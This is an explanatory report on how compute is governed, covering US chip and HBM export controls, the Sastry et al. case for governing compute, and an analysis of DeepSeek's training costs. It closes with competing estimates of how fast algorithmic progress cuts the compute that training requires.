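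The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines that relied on American technology. In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the agency's authority to many of these machines. A foreign machine could qualify because it contained a single chip made with American tools. BIS considered those tools so common that it told exporters to treat the presence of any chip as a warning sign that the rule might apply. The rule largely exempted countries that could impose comparable controls themselves, including Japan and the Netherlands.

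The same rule restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which BIS described as necessary for advanced AI models and supercomputing. It covered stacks with a memory speed of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every type of HBM then in production. The control applied to HBM sold separately, not to memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 remained on sale. The main targets were Chinese designers such as Huawei, which needed imported HBM for their own processors.

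BIS also made it harder for China to produce HBM itself. It had previously defined advanced working memory by the spacing of the lines on the chip, but manufacturers make HBM by stacking layers, which adds memory without changing that spacing. The new definition used the area of a memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre, so it covered stacks as well.

A ban on chips limits what a developer can buy that year, but a ban on chipmaking machines takes several years to limit what its domestic suppliers can make. Advance warning can undo much of the effect of a machine ban, because factories can stockpile machines before it begins. BIS later defended the speed of the 2022 rule on these grounds, using a six-month delay as its example.

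### A blunt instrument, and who pays for it

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and answered them when it revised the chip controls in 2023. Many concerned how broad the rule was. The same chip can train a translation program or simulate a missile, and the thresholds don't distinguish between these uses. One commenter objected that a civilian computer would need a licence if it contained a single controlled chip. BIS kept that provision because buyers could otherwise import the chips inside other products, but it exempted most chips designed for uses outside data centres.

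Another commenter pointed out that China's military relies mainly on older chips made in China, which the controls would hardly affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that this was true for some weapons, but replied that China needed advanced chips for its most advanced systems, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers used to design weapons. The reply didn't include an estimate of how much military work depended on the restricted products. The public case for the controls therefore depended more on what China might do with a growing supply of compute than on any measured military use.

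Commenters also warned that the controls could reduce the revenue from China that helps pay for American research, and that foreign suppliers could take over the lost sales. Small companies that did not understand the rule, they said, might stop legal exports to be safe. One commenter thought that a unilateral approach would alienate the allies whose cooperation the United States needed. Another said that the controls had already significantly helped China's own suppliers of chipmaking materials. BIS acknowledged that Chinese companies might fill gaps in the market, but said it had chosen "key gateway items" that China could not yet make, a defence that holds only until China learns to make them.

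A second Fortune (2023) article covered a report that the revised rules might cancel $5 billion of Nvidia's Chinese orders. The government had applied the rules to five Nvidia products immediately instead of allowing the usual 30 days. The immediate cost to Nvidia was smaller than that figure suggested, because other customers were waiting months for the same chips and Nvidia could sell to them instead. Its shares fell about 2.5% in early trading and then recovered. Makers of chipmaking machines, including those in allied countries, were more exposed because China was their largest market.

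### Why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or weights

Sastry and colleagues published the fullest case for controlling compute in February 2024. The 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They looked beyond China and asked which ingredient of AI any government could best use to observe, direct or restrict its development.

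The researchers begin with the importance of compute. The amount used to train notable systems grew 350-million-fold over 13 years, far faster than chips improved. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3 had large amounts of compute or had received large grants from companies that did. This shows that compute was necessary at the frontier, but not that it was sufficient. The argument for governing compute therefore depends on four further properties.

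Large clusters are detectable because they take up space and use a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, and only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellites can photograph such buildings, and their owners need permits and power connections, while an algorithm can be stored unnoticed on a laptop. But finding a data centre does not show what it is running. Most large data centres do work other than AI training, and a government could hide one underground at extra cost.

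Compute is also excludable, which means whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. The owner can disconnect a customer, and a hacker loses access once the owner notices. Someone who steals an algorithm or model weights keeps a working copy. Secrecy can keep algorithms and weights from others up to a point, but publication or theft is very hard to reverse. Sastry and colleagues cite as an example the failed American attempt in the 1970s to restrict the encryption method RSA.

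Quantifiability means an authority can count chips and look up their speed, memory and links. A research team's talent and the value of a dataset are much harder to measure. The history of the export rules makes this property look weaker than the paper suggests. BIS could count chips easily, but in just over two years it adopted and dropped a test based on link speed, added one for performance density and then added one for memory. Chip designers could also see from each measure what to change.

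The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines would be hard to break, because developing them took decades and billions of dollars. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for chips of 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre GPUs, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the large clusters outside China.

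Some of these steps are more secure points of control than others. A rich company can design its own AI chips, as Google and Amazon do, but ASML and TSMC have been much harder to replace. Control therefore depends most on companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan, which the United States can influence through its technology and alliances but does not govern.

Sastry and colleagues score each ingredient on the four properties:

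| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The scores are judgements rather than measurements. The comparison with algorithms is the clearest, because a published method is hard to detect and almost impossible to withdraw. The comparison with trained models is less clear, because only a few companies can produce the best ones, which makes their supply as concentrated as that of chips, and those companies can protect the weights. Controls are therefore more plausible for unreleased weights than for published software, though they would achieve little for a model that anyone can already download. BIS introduced a control on unreleased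 weights in January 2025.

### The limits Sastry and colleagues state

Two of the limits concern technical progress. Better algorithms and chips lower the cost of reaching a given capability, so a fixed restriction weakens over time. Large training runs would also be harder to detect if they were spread across many sites or used less advanced chips, which the 2024 paper said might become practical.

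Some dangerous systems need little compute. A specialised model for military use or biology, for example, may never require a large cluster. Running a finished model also takes few chips, so compute controls do little to stop someone who already has the weights. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for regulating development, because one large training run is easier to find than thousands of copies of the trained model.

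Controls also encourage smuggling and other evasion, and they give the target a reason to build a separate supply chain. Monitoring can expose private data or commercial secrets, and an authority that decides who may use compute gains a great deal of power. The paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the thresholds regularly and using controls on compute only where a risk justifies acting in advance. It also acknowledges that its focus on deep learning, a branch of AI that uses unusually large amounts of compute, biases it towards finding that compute is important.

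### Slowing a rival, watching for large runs and enforcing an agreement

The paper discusses many policies. Three uses of compute should be considered separately because they depend on different properties, so evidence that one works or fails may have little bearing on the others.

The American export controls are meant to slow a rival state. This depends mainly on a concentrated supply chain, in which a few suppliers can refuse to sell chips and the buyer can't get them elsewhere. Detecting every cluster in China would be useful but isn't essential. Faster software progress shortens the delay, and developers can get around it by renting chips abroad, since they don't have to import anything.

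An authority can monitor large training runs without denying anyone chips, but compute has to be detectable and quantifiable so that the authority can find the clusters and set the size above which a run must be reported. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters in the United States. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues also propose that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and report very large jobs. Renting makes monitoring easier because the company that owns the chips can see who is using them and roughly how much.

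Software progress affects monitoring differently. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After about two years, a run of just over 10²⁵ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that originally had to be reported. The authority can lower the threshold, but it would then have to watch many more companies. A state trying to slow a rival has no remedy as simple, because it cannot take back chips the rival has already bought.

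Enforcing an agreement between two governments to limit the size of training runs would require all four properties. The governments would need a common measure, a way to find undeclared clusters and some means of stopping a violation. With only a few suppliers, chips could be registered as they leave the factory. Sastry and colleagues also suggest chips that would run a very large job only with several parties' approval, and physical limits on chip-to-chip links to prevent owners from building large clusters. The link limits resemble the 2022 export rule, but the A800 and H800 suggest that a modest cut in link speed would not be enough. Much of the technology for the other proposals still needed basic research in 2024.

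The first use can also undermine the third. A country cut off from foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own factories, and their chips would be outside any registry run by the home governments of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. An agreement could still cover those chips, but only if the country let others inspect its production.

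## January 2025: what DeepSeek's cheap training run showed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that solved mathematics and programming problems about as well as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model. Anyone could download the weights. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, released a month earlier, and put the price of training V3 at $5.6 million. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, which BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* describes as the largest such loss in US stock market history.

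### Checking the $5.6 million

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost:

| Stage | H800 hours | Price at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
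| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The formula for pretraining compute makes it possible to check these hours:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so 2.788 million GPU-hours at the 16-bit peak would supply 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run needed about a third of that, an ordinary level of utilisation. But DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in 8-bit, where the chip's peak is twice as high, and measured against that peak, utilisation was only about a sixth.

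*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the work at 250 billion FLOP per token, slightly above the formula's 222 billion because it includes attention. It reports measured utilisation of 39% of the 16-bit peak, or 44% under a looser way of counting attention. The cluster processed 273 billion tokens a day, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which almost exactly matches the table.

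An outside estimate in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also came close to what DeepSeek reported. It applies general scaling formulas to V3 and arrives at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. The reported cost is therefore plausible, and V3 follows the known relationship between compute and model size. But outsiders can verify only the number of parameters, by downloading the model, and must rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens and the chip-hours.

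### What the price leaves out

DeepSeek wrote that its figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure therefore omits any failed attempts before the final run, and it also omits salaries. The final run went smoothly, and the engineers never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

The price also assumes that DeepSeek rented its chips. At the H100's release price of $34,000, buying 2,048 of them would cost about $70 million, and networking them would add $9 million at the $4,390 per connection that Zhao and colleagues estimate. Rent is a reasonable price for a single run, because the owner can use the cluster again. But a developer who wanted to repeat DeepSeek's work would also need chips for the experiments that came first. According to press reports in early 2025, DeepSeek had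 about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. If so, V3's final run used 4% of them.

R1 added little to the bill. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it took another 147,000 H800 hours, worth $294,000 at the same rent, after trials with a smaller model on older A100s. DeepSeek used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes 16 answers to each question and a program scores them. The software then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

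Advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The usual method trains a second model to estimate how good an answer should be, but comparing answers within a group makes that model unnecessary. R1-Zero, a first version that learned without human examples of reasoning, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 US mathematics contest. Based on DeepSeek's settings, this took about 5.3 million answers.

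The finished R1 scored 79.8% on that contest, compared with 79.2% for o1. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, R1 scored 30.1%, compared with 47.0% for o1.

### Which methods answered the export rules

Mixture of experts saved the most compute. In most layers of V3, a small routing program sends each token to eight of 256 specialised experts, and one shared expert processes every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 billion FLOP per token, almost ten times as many as V3. The saving disappears if most tokens go to a few experts, because the chips holding the others then sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek's software lowered the routing scores of overloaded experts after every training step. A developer with unlimited chips would have had the same reasons to use this design.

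Training in 8-bit numbers also makes sense on any recent Nvidia chip. It halves the memory needed per number and in theory doubles the speed of multiplication, but rounding errors can ruin a run. DeepSeek limited them by giving each small block of numbers its own scale. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products, which in one test produced errors of nearly 2%, so DeepSeek's software moved partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 numbers. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

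The compressed attention memory mainly helps when the model is running. To write the next token, a model needs stored results for all the earlier ones, and V3 compresses these to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. The stored results for a text of 100,000 tokens then take up 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This makes a model cheaper to serve and helps with reinforcement learning, which requires generating a lot of text. The export rules of the time did not limit a chip's memory.

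Export controls did limit the H800's links. Zhao and colleagues attribute its slower connections within a server to "regulatory compliance", and they responded by avoiding tensor parallelism, which splits each multiplication among several chips that must constantly exchange results. They also describe the eight fast network cards in each server as compensation for the slower links, although Nvidia's standard H100 server has the same number.

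Two other methods mostly addressed communication delays, though they look like responses to the export rules. V3's experts were spread over eight servers, and sending tokens to them took about as long as the calculations, so without a remedy the chips would have spent around half their time waiting. DeepSeek's DualPipe software pairs one batch of text moving forward through the model with another moving backward for corrections, and calculates for one while data for the other is in transit. The engineers also limited each token to four servers. A token crossed the slower network once per server, and faster links inside the server then carried it to the right chips.

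The slower network was InfiniBand, which the 2022 thresholds did not cover. It ran at about a quarter of the speed of the H800's internal links. The H100's full-speed links would have widened the gap to about nine to one, so limiting the number of servers would have been at least as useful. Overlapping communication with calculation would also have helped. That overlap kept up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units busy moving data, and Zhao and colleagues asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for that job.

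The number of chips was a harder limit than the slow links between them, which software had made tolerable. DeepSeek had designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" held the cluster to just over 2,000. At the same utilisation, the full network could have trained V3 in about a week, or completed a run eight times as large in the same 54 days.

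### Had the controls failed?

The Brookings commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared two days after Nvidia's shares fell. It argues that controls meant to slow China's progress may have accelerated it by pushing Chinese engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. In this view, software made up for the missing chips.

Dario Amodei argued the opposite that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and had called for stricter controls a few weeks earlier. He praised DeepSeek's engineering but argued that V3 fit an existing trend of falling costs. He wrote that American developers had seen similar savings and spent them on training better models, so cheaper training did not reduce the demand for chips.

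Amodei's argument can be roughly tested. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost between 3.6 and 9 times as much as V3. He estimated that V3 performed close to American models seven to ten months older, and guessed that the cost of a given capability fell about fourfold a year. He allowed another factor of two because V3 was weaker than Sonnet.

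| Assumed yearly fall in cost | Expected fall over 7 to 10 months | Expected fall after allowing for the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold, Amodei's guess | 2.2 to 3.2 times | 4.5 to 6.3 times |
| 1.68-fold, from OpenAI's 2020 study | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 2.7 to 3.1 times |

V3 is about on trend at the fourfold rate and ahead of it at the older, slower rate. Amodei's conclusion therefore depends on how fast software was improving and on his own estimate of how much to allow for quality. But even the comparison most favourable to DeepSeek falls far short of the popular claim that it had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

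Amodei's point about the chips themselves is stronger. American companies could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and he thought DeepSeek's had probably arrived before then. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, had also stockpiled Nvidia chips before the 2022 controls, according to BGR. The H800 calculates as fast as an H100, so V3 tested the limit on link speed, not what a developer can do without advanced chips. That limit did little, and BIS had dropped it 14 months before V3 came out. The run offers almost no evidence about the stricter 2023 rule, which could constrain DeepSeek only as newer chips replaced the ones it already owned.

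It is difficult to confirm whether the controls made DeepSeek more inventive, because nobody can observe how the company would have developed without them. Most of V3's savings came from methods that would have been worth using anyway. The investor Lee Kai-fu, quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*, attributes the company's efficiency to engineering habits from High-Flyer, which needed fast and economical computing for trading. Scarcity may have given the engineers another reason to economise.

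Amodei also went too far when he wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more resource-constrained than American AI companies. Four months later, Zhao and colleagues described a DeepSeek cluster one-eighth the size its network could support, and attributed the shortfall to regulation.

Amodei's prediction about R1 held up better. He thought several companies could make good reasoning models for a short time, because reinforcement learning was new and small amounts of compute still brought large gains. He expected this to end once companies began spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning. The American company Reflection later used about 7 million chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of its Beam model, nearly 50 times as many as R1 took, and on much faster chips.

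### Liang Wenfeng on the shortage of chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, co-wrote the paper that attributes the small cluster to regulation. His most detailed known remarks on the subject come from a 2026 meeting with investors. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told them, according to minutes quoted in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Xataka's *Cuatro chips de Huawei por uno de Nvidia* reports that he also said talent was not the bottleneck and that DeepSeek bought as many chips as it could at a reasonable price. He estimated that a model on the scale of the leading American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

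Swissinfo's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha* gives further figures from the minutes. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and considered itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies. It believed it had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. That fraction probably doesn't compare total chip stocks, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 85 times Liang's figure. In January 2025 Amodei had guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he expected the gap to grow greatly.

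The earlier reports of 50,000 chips do not necessarily contradict Liang's 20,000. The 50,000 included H20s, which have only about 15% of an H100's total processing performance.

These remarks come from a leak. Sinocism, a newsletter about China, published a translation of a transcript that another company had compiled from more than three hours of discussion. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the remarks only as widely attributed to Liang, and reports that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round days after the remarks spread online. Liang was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to describe DeepSeek's problem as one that money could solve. Still, his account agrees with what DeepSeek's engineers had written when they were not raising funds.

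DeepSeek relied entirely on Liang's own money until spring 2026, according to Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026). Its first outside funding round then raised $7.4 billion, about 1,300 times the advertised cost of training V3.

### Later models used better methods and more compute

DeepSeek's later papers describe compute as a limit more openly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports results comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5 on reasoning tests. It also acknowledges that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models, attributes this to "fewer total training FLOPs", and describes plans to use more compute for pretraining. R1 had shown the same weakness in factual recall.

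*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the models that followed. The compute figures below come from the pretraining formula.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

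V4-Flash is good evidence that software matters. DeepSeek pretrained it with about a quarter less compute than it used for V3, yet in the company's own tests it beat the base version of V3.2 on most benchmarks. V4-Pro, the more capable of the two V4 models, took three times as much compute as V3. Its pretraining would have lasted more than five months on V3's cluster at the same speed.

DeepSeek also removed the four-server limit on routing in V4 and redesigned how it divided the work among chips. With new attention methods, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token and a tenth of the attention memory that V3.2 needed at a million tokens of context. DeepSeek judged V4-Pro to be three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning benchmarks, a much smaller gap than the 12 to 18 months in Liang's minutes. A company that has put its limited compute into reasoning has an advantage on such benchmarks,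 and DeepSeek reports in the same paper that V4-Pro is weaker than Google's best model in general knowledge.

DeepSeek's low prices attracted more users than it could always serve. Its servers went down for about five hours in October 2026, and The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports that some experts blamed a lack of compute. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that by December the company was also serving customers on Huawei's chips. This gave it a non-Nvidia source of compute for running models.

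## How fast better software cuts the compute a model needs

DeepSeek pretrained V4-Flash with less compute than V3 and got a better model. Other developers make similar reductions every year, and how fast these add up largely determines how long a chip shortage can hold a country back. Researchers disagree widely about the rate, and the error bars on estimates collected by Epoch AI run from about a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold reduction in compute a year.

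### A curve that moves to the left

Suppose a developer trains the same design at several sizes and plots each model's capability against its training compute. The points form a rising curve. Better methods or better data move the curve to the left, because the developer now reaches each level with less compute. Software progress is the speed of that movement, measured as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability. The size of a single shift is the compute-equivalent gain, g:

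Capability of the new method at F FLOP = capability of the old method at g × F FLOP

If g is 4, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model that would previously have taken 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer can train the old model with a quarter of the compute, or use the same compute to train a better one.

Many researchers call these reductions in compute "algorithmic progress", although they include gains from better data. Better kernels and higher utilisation don't count, because they add to the supply of compute. The cost of running a finished model is a separate matter, though some of the best-known estimates measure it.

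### Tracing the cheapest model at each level

The simplest way to measure the fall in compute is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet's level of accuracy, using networks they could train themselves. Retraining hundreds of large language models would be too expensive, so later researchers have used published models. For each one, they need a release date, a benchmark score and an estimate of its training compute, since companies often keep the actual figure secret.

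Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate, one of those on Epoch AI's list, uses models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher grouped the models by their average score on about ten benchmarks and, for each of a dozen score levels, drew a line showing how the compute needed to reach that level fell over time. The median line fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average was almost 60-fold a year, because a few lines were much steeper than the rest, including one that fell 30,000-fold. Scher's best guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

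Extreme results like these come from having only a handful of models on each line. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If compute needs fell fivefold every month, they would fall 244-million-fold in a year. A simpler explanation for the gap is that xAI used more compute than it needed. Underestimates of compute also distort the results more than overestimates do, because a model whose estimate is too low can determine the whole line, while one whose estimate is too high usually drops out.

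The estimated rate also depends on the performance threshold chosen. Epoch AI found that an easy threshold and a hard one can give rates that differ by around a factor of ten. Early methods can reach an easy threshold with moderately more compute, so later methods seem to add little. But early methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard threshold, which makes later methods look far better.

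### Fitting one formula to all the models

The other approach uses every model in the dataset, not just the cheapest. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They started with a scaling law for a model with N parameters and D training tokens, and added two terms for software, q_N and q_D:

Loss = E + A ÷ (N × q_N)^α + B ÷ (D × q_D)^β

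E is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The q terms describe how well a model uses its parameters and its data. If q_D doubles, the developer needs half as many tokens for the same result. The researchers assumed that both terms grow by a constant percentage each year and fitted the growth rates to the data. The pretraining compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, usually rounded to three. The 95% range for this yearly factor was originally 1.8 to 6.3, but a recalculation with updated data widened it to 1.5 to 64.

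This method doesn't require choosing a threshold, but according to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), it needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out a more serious problem. The formula treats every laboratory's software as equally good in a given year, but some laboratories have better methods than others, and the quality of their methods affects how much data and compute they choose to use. Suppose a laboratory with superior methods can beat its rivals with a modest dataset and stops there. The sample then contains good models trained on little data, so the fit underestimates how much additional data helps and attributes too much of the improvement in models over time to software. If the laboratories with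 the best methods also have the largest datasets, the fit attributes too little to software.

Whitfill could not establish which case applies, but one clue is that experiments that hold the method constant put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37, while the 2024 study put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so using the higher value would cut the estimate to about a ninth. This correction applies to the growth rate, so a 2.7-fold yearly fall in required compute would become about 1.1-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and Besiroglu's team had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data. Ho has since described the criticism as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

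Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced the problem by measuring the effect of compute separately. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then related the scale to training compute:

Capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, assuming that Meta used the same methods and data within each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which corresponds to an annual compute saving of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold. The estimate of k comes from only 12 models, and it varies between generations. Estimating k from the first Llama generation alone gives a fivefold saving, while Llama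 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

### Why the estimates disagree

The studies hold different things fixed, and the strictest comparison comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contestants all train a model of about 124 million parameters on the same text, so they can improve only the training method. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), calculates that the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to the contest's records in 2026. Including changes in data raises this to about 2.2-fold. Both figures describe a tiny model, and the contest's founder has said that some of the winning tricks are unlikely to work on larger ones.

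Better data accounts for part of the remaining difference. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest version of GPT-2 on a test of common sense using fewer than 30 billion tokens, while OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion. He trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. Gundlach thinks much of the gain came from using data better, because OpenAI had shown its model the same text many times. The quality of the text may have contributed a factor of two to four. Karpathy's model may also have scored well because educational pages resemble this particular test.

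In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) tested the effect of data quality under more controlled conditions. They added varying amounts of noise to training data and built a measure of quality into a scaling law. With cleaner data, a smaller model trained with less compute could reach the same loss, although moderate noise did limited harm.

Data and methods are easier to separate when the total saving is known. Karpathy's nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 in 2026, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) roughly breaks down this 600-fold saving: sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better training methods, 2.5-fold from using the chips better and eightfold from better data. Only the methods and data count as software progress in the sense used here. Together they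 account for a 40-fold saving over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year.

Frontier developers can do much more to improve data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain the fastest estimates. A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two have fairly similar designs. Better data is one explanation. Another is that some methods save more compute in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, to such methods.

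Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes measured progress look even faster because researchers normally count the compute used to train the new model but not its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models where they could identify them, while Scher kept them. Scher's choice makes sense for measuring how quickly followers can catch up, since a company with access to a stronger model can save that compute. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so the same figure would exaggerate how fast it can advance.

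Post-training is the largest gap in the data. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved scores on some science and mathematics tests about as much as using ten times the training compute would have. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this with the gain from the Transformer on some benchmarks. The 2024 study could not include reasoning models, because it covered only pretraining and its data ended in 2023. Newer studies include the higher scores but often leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning, so recent models appear to have needed less training compute than they did. Some developers also train specifically for the benchmarks, which raises scores more than usefulness.

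Reasoning models also move some of the cost from training to use, because they write more text for each answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model that achieves a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to October 2025. To isolate the effect of software, they looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After they adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price still fell about threefold a year.

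This is close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, which the pretraining estimate hardly reflects. The paper also questions Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, which appears to include better use of hardware. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation might drop from 60% to 40% before its engineers bring it back to 60%. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold software gain and multiplying it by the growth in chips would count the same improvement twice.

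The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), combines four older results into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli wanted to know how cheaply companies could run AI researchers, so gave half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' price-based result. The other half comes from the 2024 pretraining study, a similar study of image recognition, and an estimate of only 1.1-fold a year for methods whose benefit does not grow with scale. So although the estimate is recent, it contains little new information about the cost of training a current model.

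| Source | Data | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012 to 2023 | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss | 2.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Training compute for a fixed capability score | 6-fold |
| Scher | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Least training compute for a fixed benchmark score | 16-fold (median) or almost 60-fold (weighted average) |
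| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices of open-weight models, 2024 to 2025 | Running cost for a fixed score, without hardware gains | 3-fold |
| Gundlach | GPT-2 and NanoGPT records, 2019 to 2026 | Training compute with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates | Mainly running cost | 2.5-fold |

In February 2026, Ho's own estimate was that better software cuts the training compute a model needs, including post-training, about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He added that his estimate might change from day to day. A comparison of two OpenAI models supports at least the lower part of that range. gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and scores in other GPT models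 to estimate that the compute needed fell two- to fivefold a year.

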